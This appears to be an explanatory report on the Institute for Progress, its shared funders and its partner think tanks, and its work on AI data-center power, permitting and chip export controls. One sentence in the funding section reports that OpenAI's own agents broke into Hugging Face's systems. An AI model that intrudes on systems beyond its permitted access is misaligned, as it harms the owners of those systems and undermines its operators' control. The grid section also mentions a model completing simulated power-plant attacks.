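# How the Institute for Progress works with other AI policy organizations, and where it differs from them

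## What the Institute for Progress is, who funds it and who has worked for it

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it in 2022 to bring US policymakers ideas for speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress. Its staff write reports, brief congressional offices and help federal agencies with technical questions. AI is one of several subjects it covers, and there it works with, and sometimes against, a fairly small set of other policy organizations. Many of them, like IFP, have taken money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

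### Founders and method

Both founders came from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to moderate Democrats, where Stapp directed technology policy and Watney directed innovation policy. Both had earlier held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Between those jobs, Watney worked at the R Street Institute, and Stapp worked at the Niskanen Center and then the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), according to ICLE's profile *Alec Stapp*. Each had therefore worked on both sides of the usual party line before they founded an organization that tries to win support for the same ideas from both parties.

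The FAQ on the Institute for Progress' *Team* page lists five policy areas: metascience (how science funding and scientific institutions could produce more breakthroughs), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Within these areas, IFP looks for issues that are important, tractable and neglected, meaning that success would really matter, there is an opening to make progress now, and few other people are already working on the problem. It applies this test within fields as well as between them. On immigration, for instance, it compares pushing for comprehensive reform in Congress with the much smaller job of clarifying what the executive branch can already do with little-used visa categories. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, have long used the same three criteria to choose causes, and Open Philanthropy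 used them too.

IFP mostly prefers quiet work. In a 2022 interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, Watney placed its strategy between staying out of sight and running a loud activist campaign. He endorsed the "Secret Congress" theory, which holds that the bills most likely to pass are the ones that cable news and the front pages ignore. IFP says it judges itself by "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes in policy that would not have happened without it, and tries not to judge itself by how many papers it publishes. That is a sensible goal, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether IFP meets it, especially when the work is quiet. One visible result is a 2023 partnership with the National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding risky research.

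The Institute for Progress (IFP) devotes less of its output to AI than its reputation in AI circles might suggest. Of the seventeen publications featured on its home page in November 2026, three were about AI: one on widening the American lead over China, one on preparing for AI systems that do AI research, and one on the Energy Department's program to apply AI to science. Seven were about infrastructure, mainly transit and permits, and three were about high-skilled immigration.

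### The organizations around it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank in Washington. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research center at Georgetown University. In its 2025 annual report, CSET (2026) described itself as the first Washington think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET in 2019, became its interim executive director in September 2025.

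The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is younger and has a narrower focus. It studies AI standards, international governance and compute (the chips and data centers that AI models need). It began publishing in September 2023 with money from Rethink Priorities, a research group linked to effective altruism, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, Semafor, 2023).

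Employ America began with macroeconomic policy, arguing for full employment, and now also works on energy and industrial finance. Arnab Datta, IFP's director of infrastructure policy, has also worked there. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-of-center technology policy think tank. ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast on China, technology and US policy. The abundance movement is a loose, cross-party group of people rather than an organization. They want government to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure and to do science.

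### The money

IFP received a large grant from Open Philanthropy before it launched publicly. *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, lists $2,215,000 over a year and a half, awarded in October 2021 for research and advocacy on subjects including immigration and science policy. The grant seems to have grown after it was first made. In July 2022, Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Institute for Progress*, still put it at $1.6 million, and Open Philanthropy revised its figure that September. In 2023, Open Philanthropy made three more grants for general support, totaling $9,341,660 over three years.

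Other early backers came from technology and cryptocurrency. Pablo lists $480,000 from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Pablo also lists support from Bankman-Fried himself, Emergent Ventures (a grant program at Mercatus), and Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. IFP now names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Open Philanthropy as supporters, but it doesn't give amounts, so readers cannot work out each funder's share of its budget.

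The same funder has supported all five think tanks introduced above. The table totals grants that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have listed. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

| Recipient | Listed grants | Total | Funder's program area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019, August 2021 | $93.9 million | AI risk |
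| IAPS | January 2024, April 2024, April 2025 | $15.4 million | AI risk |
| CNAS | Six, the earliest from September 2018 | $14.1 million | Mostly AI risk |
| IFP | October 2021, and three in 2023 | $11.6 million | Innovation policy |
| Employ America | Five, the first in April 2019 | $4.8 million | Macroeconomic policy |
| FAI | June 2023, July 2024 | $1.0 million | AI risk |

These totals are minimums. They leave out, for example, an August 2017 grant to CNAS and a January 2021 grant to CSET.

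Open Philanthropy more or less created CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a founding grant of $55,000,000 over five years, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38,920,000 over three. CSET has called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put the total for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

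CNAS, by contrast, was an established institution that took on AI work with this money. Open Philanthropy gave it $400,352 in 2018 so that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, could keep talking to national security officials about the danger of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy then provided smaller sums, including $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on military AI, $24,350 for planning, and another $116,744 in October 2020. In July 2022, CNAS received a much larger grant of $5,149,398 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Good Ventures lists a successor grant of $8,324,325, also over three years.

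IAPS has grown fastest. Good Ventures' records show that it received $3,011,895 in January 2024 and $828,049 that April. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, also from Good Ventures, lists its largest grant, $11,510,081 over two years from April 2025. That is almost exactly as much as all of IFP's listed grants combined.

Open Philanthropy has stopped funding the other two groups, FAI and Employ America, at least through the programs that had paid them. It gave FAI $552,500 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* records a final $423,500 a year later. An exit grant is a last payment that supports a grantee while it finds other donors. Employ America's last listed grant from Open Philanthropy was also an exit grant, of $1,250,000, meant to cover about a year of operations. Both groups have since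 had support from the Hewlett Foundation, a large California philanthropy. Hewlett Foundation's *Employ America* records $800,000 in September 2024, and Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* describes support for FAI's work on modernizing Congress.

The last column of the table matters for the argument over influence because it shows that CSET, IAPS, FAI and (for the most part) CNAS were funded from a budget for reducing risks from advanced AI, while IFP was funded from one for innovation policy, which aims at faster growth. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy merged the innovation policy budget and its housing work into a new Abundance and Growth Fund. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) promised at least $120 million over three years, with $60 million from Good Ventures and the rest from other donors, including Patrick Collison.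 They wrote that the funder had helped to found IFP, and they listed IFP's work with the National Science Foundation among their grantees' successes. They also put the funder's grants for science and technology policy since 2021 at a little over $20 million, of which IFP would have received roughly half.

### The people

Matt Clancy, an economist of innovation, first ran the fund on an interim basis and now directs it. He is a former IFP fellow, and the two jobs overlapped, since IFP's team page lists him as a non-resident senior fellow and gives Open Philanthropy as his employer. Non-resident fellows advise IFP and join particular projects while working elsewhere. Two others, the economists Chad Jones and Benjamin Jones, produced estimates that Berger and Reid cite in their economic case for the fund. These ties show how small the field is, but the citations are not especially suspicious,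 because both economists are leading scholars of growth and anyone writing on the subject would probably cite them.

The same page names three outside board members: Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group; Zachary Graves of FAI; and Tamara Winter of Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the Collisons' company. The page was still online in June 2026, but the list may be out of date. The page uses the name Open Philanthropy, which the funder dropped in November 2025, and gives Tim Fist's old title, director of emerging technology policy.

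Fist is now IFP's president. Stapp, who was co-chief executive with Watney, is now the sole chief executive. Janet Egan has taken over emerging technology. Lawfare's profile *Janet Egan* listed her at CNAS as recently as June 2026.

Watney left the institute to join Coefficient Giving, which funds it. Coefficient Giving announced his newly created position on July 9, 2026, in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He oversees its work on US AI policy, its Abundance and Growth Fund and its relations with government. Luke Muehlhauser, who helped recruit him, had previously run the US AI policy grants. Muehlhauser was also the grant investigator (the staff member who vets a proposal) for CSET's founding grant and some of the early funding for CNAS. His team has turned toward international policy and may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving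 hopes Watney will eventually take over all of them. Watney said he wanted to "scale what we learned across the broader policy ecosystem", and he is hiring grantmakers to do it.

### The dispute over one funder's influence

Complaints about the funder's reach predate Watney's appointment. In October 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One complaint was that, with so many advisers worried about an AI catastrophe, lawmakers might neglect more ordinary harms. Another was that the network had ties to leading AI companies that might benefit from the resulting policies. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the findings in a Fortune article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*,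 and called the influence covert.

Matsakis's Semafor article, published the same month, covered think tanks. She reported that Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Citing one unnamed person, she also reported that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS; neither organization replied to her. She thought the new groups differed on details but belonged to "the same broad ideological tradition", and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. She did not mention IFP, which fits the description less well than IAPS does because most of its work has nothing to do with AI catastrophe and its grants came from the growth budget.

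By 2026 critics had turned to the AI companies themselves, above all Anthropic. Crozier (2026) made the charge against Anthropic in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' valuations if a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, comes anywhere near true. Berger told Semafor that new AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, though no donor has committed to it. One of Stan's examples is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI called in Redwood after OpenAI's own agents broke into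 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

IFP partly answers this concern by saying that it accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments, and that "the vast majority" of its support is unrestricted, meaning it is not tied to particular projects. Unrestricted money protects a think tank's individual papers, because no grant agreement sets their topics. It protects the organization less well, since a donor who dislikes the papers can still decline to renew. The rule against corporate donations does not cover the case Stan describes, in which someone gets rich from AI shares and gives through a foundation.

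The funder's defenders can also point to the money on the other side, though the comparison is weaker than it looks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. That is more than the roughly $141 million in the table, which covers six organizations and most of a decade. But grants to think tanks may well do more per dollar, because they pay for the people who draft the proposals, while election money buys advertisements. Election money also supports both sides. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the donors, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found that super PACs favoring AI safety or hostile to the industry had spent $44.4 million by November 6, against $27.9 million from the PACs of investors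 and companies that want lighter rules.

The grant records show that one donor provides a good part of the funding for several organizations that advise the government on AI, but not that it tells them what to think. IFP has kept working with FAI and Employ America even though neither still depends on the grants they once shared, which is some evidence that the donor doesn't direct their views.

Watney's move gives critics a more concrete case than they had in 2023. IFP's last listed grants covered three years from 2023, so they run out at about the time he changed jobs. The innovation budget that paid for them is now part of the Abundance and Growth Fund, so a renewal request would normally go to Clancy, a former IFP fellow who works under Watney, IFP's co-founder. Coefficient Giving praised IFP's "incredible track record" in the announcement that introduced him. CNAS, CSET and IAPS will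 increasingly ask Watney for AI funding, and he used to head an organization that they work with on some questions and may want to contradict on others. That could make a junior researcher hesitate to criticize an IFP proposal, even if nobody behaves badly.

There are ordinary reasons for the appointment. Funders often hire from the groups they have backed because people who know the field work there, and Watney has said that he wants the job to combine ambition with pluralism. A recusal rule would address the most obvious conflict of interest by keeping him out of decisions on IFP. Neither the July announcement nor his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney*, contains one. Coefficient Giving may have such a rule internally, and as long as Muehlhauser's team still makes some US grants, someone else could handle an application from IFP for AI work. But outsiders can't tell who decides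 unless Coefficient Giving publishes that information.

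## Building AI data centers: work with Employ America, FAI and the abundance movement

Arnab Datta is the closest link between the Institute for Progress (IFP) and Employ America. IFP lists him as both its director of infrastructure policy and a senior counsel at Employ America. He is a lawyer who previously worked for Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat.

Between October and December 2023, the two groups published "Hot Rocks", a four-part series on next-generation geothermal energy. Older geothermal plants depend on natural underground reservoirs of hot water. Newer ones pump cold water through hot rock that drillers have fractured and bring it back up hot, so companies could build plants in many more places. After an introduction, the series covered how public policy had sped up the shale boom, what was holding geothermal back, and which policies might help. Shale was a natural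 comparison because the newer plants borrow its drilling and fracking methods.

### From geothermal energy to data centers

Datta later wrote "Compute in America", IFP's series on building AI data centers in the United States, with Tim Fist and Brian Potter. In the final part, from 2025, IFP returned to geothermal energy and put numbers on the comparison with shale. A set of three wells can produce about 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt data center would need 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. Drillers had sunk far more than that in each major shale region over the previous five years. About 61% of oil and gas workers already have the skills geothermal projects need.

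The calculation assumes that the heat and the money are available. IFP acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that these plants work at utility scale. The pilot it cited, Project Red by the company Fervo, produced 3.5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of what one such data center would use.

The series also covered finance at length, one of Employ America's main subjects. IFP wrote that new kinds of power plants often don't get built because investors, lenders and power buyers each want someone else to bear the risk of delays and overruns, a problem it called "the cost of uncertainty." NuScale, the first company to win US approval for a small modular reactor design, had lined up a group of Utah utilities as customers. When material prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked them to commit to 80% of the plant's output instead of 26%, at a price about 50% higher. They refused, and the deal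 collapsed. IFP wanted the government and cash-rich technology companies to take on some of this risk.

By IFP's arithmetic, getting power quickly matters much more to those companies than getting it cheaply. A data center using Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip to build, including the chip itself, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity adds only about 5%, or roughly $560 a year. If the price of power doubled, the owner would pay another $560 a year per chip, about as much as it loses when a chip sits idle for 18 days.

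### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed trading that speed for security. In a Special Compute Zone, the federal government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters at the time. A White House "czar" would run the program and start by reviewing possible sites: federal land, old coal plants, places with existing nuclear capacity, and areas with good geothermal prospects. Developers can put a training cluster almost anywhere with enough power, since it doesn't need to be near customers.

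The government would then use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Under Title I, it could make manufacturers fill data center orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear before other commercial orders. Under Title III, it could lend money for new power plants or promise to buy what they produce. Only Title III would expand supply. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so using Title I to put data centers first would delay other buyers' orders.

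IFP wanted to shorten or bypass permitting reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project. It suggested emergency procedures, a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, and new NEPA exclusions so that federal loans could pay for early steps such as design. It also suggested keeping some environmental studies secret on security grounds, partly because that would make it harder for opponents to sue.

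In return, the firms would have to protect their chips, networks, supply chains and staff against the best state-backed hackers. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal by Fist, lists what the government would do to help. Intelligence agencies would warn operators about weaknesses, a red team would try to break in, and officials would screen staff and track shipments of equipment.

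IFP justified this bargain as a remedy for a market failure. If China stole a powerful model, the United States as a whole could suffer, but the company that built the model would bear only part of the loss. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't. Making security a condition of getting power quickly would let a company invest in it without putting itself at a disadvantage.

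The reasoning is sound, but the bargain works only if companies can't get power quickly some other way. Meta is paying for ten new gas-fired plants for its 5-gigawatt campus in Louisiana (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, *AI First*, 2026). That is the size IFP had in mind. Meta didn't need a Special Compute Zone to start on it, and every project like this reduces the government's bargaining power.

### The Playbook

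Fist's chapter belongs to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of policy proposals published in May 2025. The collection's *America's Techno-Industrial Crossroads* lists four publishers: IFP, FAI, the conservative think tank American Compass, and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. The playbook's proposals cover industrial power, national security and "frontier innovation", and include one on chip exports. Kelvin Yu, a fellow at FAI, wrote the foreword.

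The zones chapter shows how closely these groups work together. Fist was also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS when he wrote it, and he recommended a 2024 report by FAI's Thomas Hochman on the rules that slow power for data centers. The partnership with the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation is more awkward for IFP. The Alliance is a trade group whose members include Meta, Palantir and the investment firm a16z, according to *An Argument with The Argument* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026). IFP takes no corporate donations, but here it shared a cover with the foundation that bears the trade group's name. Critics can point to this documented tie, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the proposal's security conditions would cost such companies money.

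### The abundance movement

IFP helped organize the abundance movement's first two annual conferences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Abundance 2024* (2024) lists IFP and FAI among six hosts of the first, in Washington that October. The second drew more than 600 people and had fifteen co-hosts, according to Trembath (2025), who helped plan it. Employ America was one of the organizers this time, Barro reported in *Abundance Is a Bipartisan Project*. He put Employ America on the center-left and IFP on the center-right, despite the IFP founders' background at the Progressive Policy Institute.

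The movement's members mostly agree that permits take too long. In December 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act, a permitting bill, by 221 to 196. As Reason (2025) reported, a late change made it easier for the president to cancel recently approved projects, and the American Clean Power Association withdrew its support. Senate Democrats had already said the bill did too little for transmission lines and clean energy.

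IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026) addresses the problem of cancellations. The party out of power has little reason to vote for faster permits if the president can still cancel the projects it cares about. The two lead Democratic negotiators, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, had paused talks because the Trump administration was blocking offshore wind farms. IFP backed the FREEDOM Act, a bipartisan bill to protect projects that already have permits. In October 2026, IFP described a new proposal, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet".

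The abundance movement's agreement on permits doesn't extend to AI. In The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, a critic of the movement, points out that its main organizing group, Inclusive Abundance, made AI one of its five core policy areas. Yet Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the movement's 2025 conference on stage, said of AI, "We want nothing to do with that." Gyauch-Lewis also counted as many sessions on AI as on housing at the conference, whose sponsors included two technology trade groups. The article wrongly credits Patrick Collison with the half of the Abundance and Growth Fund that Good Ventures promised.

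Jerusalem Demsas, a journalist whose magazine The Argument is friendly to the movement, replied that data center developers don't need the movement's help and that the bills its core groups work on "have nothing to do with data centers". Gyauch-Lewis answered that FAI's infrastructure director had told Congress that data centers should be exempt from environmental review.

Demsas's claim doesn't fit IFP, though it may be right about the movement's housing groups. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) lists the FREEDOM Act and other permitting reforms as ways to supply enough electricity for AI. A permitting bill can help power data centers without mentioning them, so someone who wants housing and trains may unintentionally end up in a coalition for AI infrastructure.

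### What the federal government did

In January 2025, before IFP finished its proposal, President Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure that opened federal land to data centers and set some security requirements. IFP found three problems with the order: it lacked a full plan for permits or scarce equipment, required data centers to use only clean energy, and set security rules too weak to stop theft by foreign governments. IFP asked President Trump for a new order that would fix all three and accept natural gas as a large part of the near-term energy supply.

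The Energy Department identified sixteen federal sites for data centers that April, as the AI Now Institute noted, and in July Trump replaced Biden's order with his own order on permits. Both steps fit what IFP had asked for, but many others wanted them too, so it is hard to say how much IFP's proposal mattered.

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, to begin writing rules for connecting very large users to the grid, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). One idea was a faster path for "curtailable" users, meaning those that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. The Institute for Progress supported this idea in formal comments but wanted FERC to reserve the faster path for data centers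 that also met security standards.

IFP expanded on that idea in June 2026 in "A Speed-for-Security Bargain for AI Data Centers". It explained that an aluminum smelter takes time to power down, which gives grid operators a chance to react, while a data center can drop or add gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second (Institute for Progress, 2026). A hacker who took over the data center's control software could cause these swings repeatedly. IFP thought the danger had grown since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, completed a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling system in three of ten attempts. The industry's reliability body had issued only voluntary guidance on security, and IFP expected no binding rules before 2028.

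This bargain was narrower than the one IFP had proposed for Special Compute Zones, where security meant stopping China from stealing AI models. The new conditions were meant to protect the systems that connect a data center to the grid. That suits FERC, which is concerned with grid reliability, but a company could meet the conditions and still leave its models easy to steal.

On June 18, FERC issued orders to six regional grid operators instead of a national rule. The American Action Forum thought this approach would hold up better against legal challenges from the states. The operators must accommodate large users that either build next to a power plant or cut their demand at peak times, according to Latitude Media. Two months later, Fist and colleagues asked Congress to write the faster path into law and extend it to regions without an independent grid operator, but they did not repeat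 the security condition.

The twentieth of their report's 23 recommendations is about electricity. They cite a projection that data centers, which used 4 to 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, could need between 9 and 17 percent by the end of the decade. They note that China generated more than twice as much electricity as the US in 2025. They want faster connections and permits, and they want Congress to stop single states from blocking transmission lines that benefit a whole region. They would also set up a fund through which data center developers pay for the grid upgrades they need and insure other customers in case a promised facility is never built. They estimate that the largest cloud companies alone could put $15 to $25 billion into the fund over five years.

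### Moratoria and zones that communities choose

By then the main obstacle in many places was local opposition. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in June that more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting about 1,500 planned data centers. Brookings cited a count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. New York paused permits for the largest new data centers, Texas halted grid approvals until it finished an audit, and fourteen states were considering moratoria. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July the idea was "going mainstream" among Democrats.

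Much of the case for a moratorium is local. Neighbors complain that they get air pollution, noise, strained water supplies and higher electricity bills in exchange for a handful of permanent jobs. There is evidence for the complaint about bills, including Dallas Fed research, cited in IFP's June paper, which found that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices in the areas where they cluster. People also object to secrecy. In Memphis, more than a dozen officials signed nondisclosure agreements about a data center that Elon Musk's xAI was building, and some city council members knew nothing about it, The New Republic reported. For Gyauch-Lewis, this shows why public meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits matter, though the abundance movement often treats them as obstacles.

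Other opponents think the country is building too much. An opinion piece in Common Dreams supported a pause partly because AI models might be close to their limits and might never earn back the investment. The first doubt has become harder to defend. Fist and colleagues cite measurements showing that the length of the software tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every seven months. Slow Boring, a newsletter sympathetic to the abundance movement, suggests that some talk of an AI bubble may be motivated reasoning, because it lets people defend climate targets without admitting that meeting them would mean giving up something useful.

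Yau and colleagues, writing for the progressive Climate and Community Institute, see federal support for data centers as proof that the government can build quickly when it wants to, and they would rather it built clean energy, housing and transit. Their case doesn't depend on AI failing. They want a public planning authority to shrink the build-out, close excess private data centers and develop publicly owned computing. IFP also believes the government can build quickly, and uses the wartime-style effort to develop COVID vaccines as a model. The two disagree about whether leading the world in AI is worth the electricity and who should decide.

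IFP responds to the moratoria in the twenty-first recommendation of its August report. Fist and colleagues argue that blocking data centers would help America's rivals and weaken the US in negotiations with them over AI risks. They recommend that Congress create special industrial zones, but only where the state and the affected local governments agree. Federal agencies would choose among the volunteered sites after checking each one's energy supply, security and environmental suitability. Projects in the chosen zones would get faster permits.

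Before that, developers would have to sign an enforceable agreement with the host community. It could include direct payments, guaranteed tax revenue, apprenticeships, school funding or computing time for a local university. Developers would also have to provide enough new power for their own needs and pay for grid upgrades. Congress would fund independent advisers so that small towns could bargain on equal terms. IFP thinks some towns would agree. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a data center moratorium because it did not exempt one that the town of Jay wanted on the site of a closed paper mill.

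This is a change from the original Special Compute Zones. In 2025, IFP favored federal land partly because local governments have little control over it, and it was willing to use secrecy to make lawsuits harder. In 2026, it proposed starting with local consent and a public process. Developers' main obligations also changed from protecting their models to paying their neighbors and covering costs that would otherwise fall on other customers. IFP separately recommended security guidelines and a secure government prototype, so the government would no longer offer fast permits in exchange for protection against theft.

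The new version answers the complaints about secrecy and bills fairly well. It does less for people in the next town, who may breathe the same exhaust without getting a vote or a payment, and it offers nothing to those who oppose AI itself. It works best if communities can refuse a data center. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (August 2026) reported on court challenges to local bans. If judges strike those bans down, developers will have less reason to offer a town anything for its consent.

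## Controlling chip exports: work with CNAS, IAPS, CSET and ChinaTalk

Building data centers gives American companies more computing power. IFP also works on limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can get, and its closest partners in this work are CNAS and IAPS. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes these limits, as do the analysts who think the US gains by selling those chips to China.

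### Why the US controls chips

The chips needed to train an AI model are physical goods that very few companies can make, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. In October 2022, the US restricted China's access to AI chips and to the tools for making them. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, officials had noticed that models improved when trained with more computing power, so access to the best chips seemed necessary for building the best AI. Japan and the Netherlands, the two other countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar controls.

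IFP's Tim Fist defended the controls before the House science committee in April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a strong, cheap model, which led some people to conclude that the controls had failed. Fist pointed out that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, and that its founder had said the company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money. He called export controls the main and perhaps the only obstacle to China matching the US in AI. If he is right, the US lead in AI depends heavily on how well the government enforces them.

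### Counting smuggled chips

Fist had been studying AI chip smuggling with Erich Grunewald, a researcher on the compute policy team at IAPS. In October 2023, they estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 AI chips would reach China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their update, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which CNAS published in June 2025, concluded that such an effort was well under way. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, eleven times the earlier figure.

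Grunewald and Fist drew part of their evidence from journalists. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Singapore had arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s.

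They also argued more generally that China has smuggled American technology for a long time, usually without anyone being punished, and that Chinese AI companies have a strong motive to continue. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

To quantify this, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs. They modeled two smuggling routes, according to CNAS's summary of the paper. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from chipmakers or server builders, and send some of the chips to China.

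The results ranged from 10,000 smuggled chips to several hundred thousand, which could have provided 1% to 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a nuisance to a serious weakening of the controls. Grunewald and Fist warn that the range describes possible outcomes and isn't a tally of confirmed cases. They also call the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable, since several sellers may be advertising the same chips. Yet they write elsewhere in the paper that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is more confident than a range starting at 10,000 justifies.

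The paper's recommendations start from the government's limited ability to detect smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. The paper recommended that Congress raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million, as the White House had asked. It also recommended that Congress reward whistleblowers with a share of penalties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does, and let private citizens sue smugglers on the government's behalf. Intelligence agencies, it said, should give BIS more leads.

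Other recommendations would give industry more of the work. Chip companies would check their customers more carefully, and exporters would have to notify BIS whenever controlled chips went abroad or changed owners. Chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

The paper is the clearest example of joint work among these organizations. Grunewald worked at IAPS, Fist held posts at both IFP and CNAS, CNAS published the paper, and their shared funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for it. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the conclusions are Grunewald and Fist's own. If a congressional aide hears similar smuggling figures from IFP, CNAS and IAPS, those figures may all come from the same two people.

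### Chips that can show where they are

For the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, IFP technology fellow Tao Burga wrote a proposal centered on location checks. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposes that BIS treat chips differently depending on how easy they are to smuggle or misuse, which would give chip companies a commercial reason to make more secure ones.

Burga wanted to tighten an exception in the January 2025 rules. It let each company in many partly restricted countries import up to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a license. The exception set no limit for a country as a whole, and a smuggler could set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips in countries that BIS trusts less or suspects of passing chips on, including Malaysia, Singapore and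 India. Companies there could still import up to 1,700 if the chips carried a new "High Security" certificate.

This version of conditional controls only tightens export restrictions, though such controls could in principle loosen them. Secured chips keep the old limit, and all others get a lower one. Burga saw that as an advantage because the controls would be no weaker than before if someone broke the security features. He ruled out using the certificates to allow sales to China or Russia, since a determined government might well defeat the protections.

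Burga's precedent was a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. The big American cloud companies built services to meet that standard and now advertise that they do. Encryption was already a mature technology, but some of the features Burga wanted for chips still need years of research, so he suggested phasing the features in, starting with location checks.

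In the simplest location check, a secure server sends the chip a short message, or "ping", and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method can place a chip within an area tens to hundreds of miles across without revealing anything about the owner's data, and Burga says the most advanced chips can already support it.

A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. If the owner takes the chip offline, BIS learns only that it should investigate. A smuggler could also try to extract the secret key that identifies a chip and send forged replies from somewhere else. Burga thinks only a government could do this for thousands of chips, and even a government would find it slow and expensive. An area hundreds of miles wide may also straddle China's border.

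Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center in Malaysia, the chips there will pass every location check. Burga's proposal includes other features for this problem, such as meters that record how a chip is used and licenses the chip needs to keep running at full speed. These features are among the harder ones to build securely.

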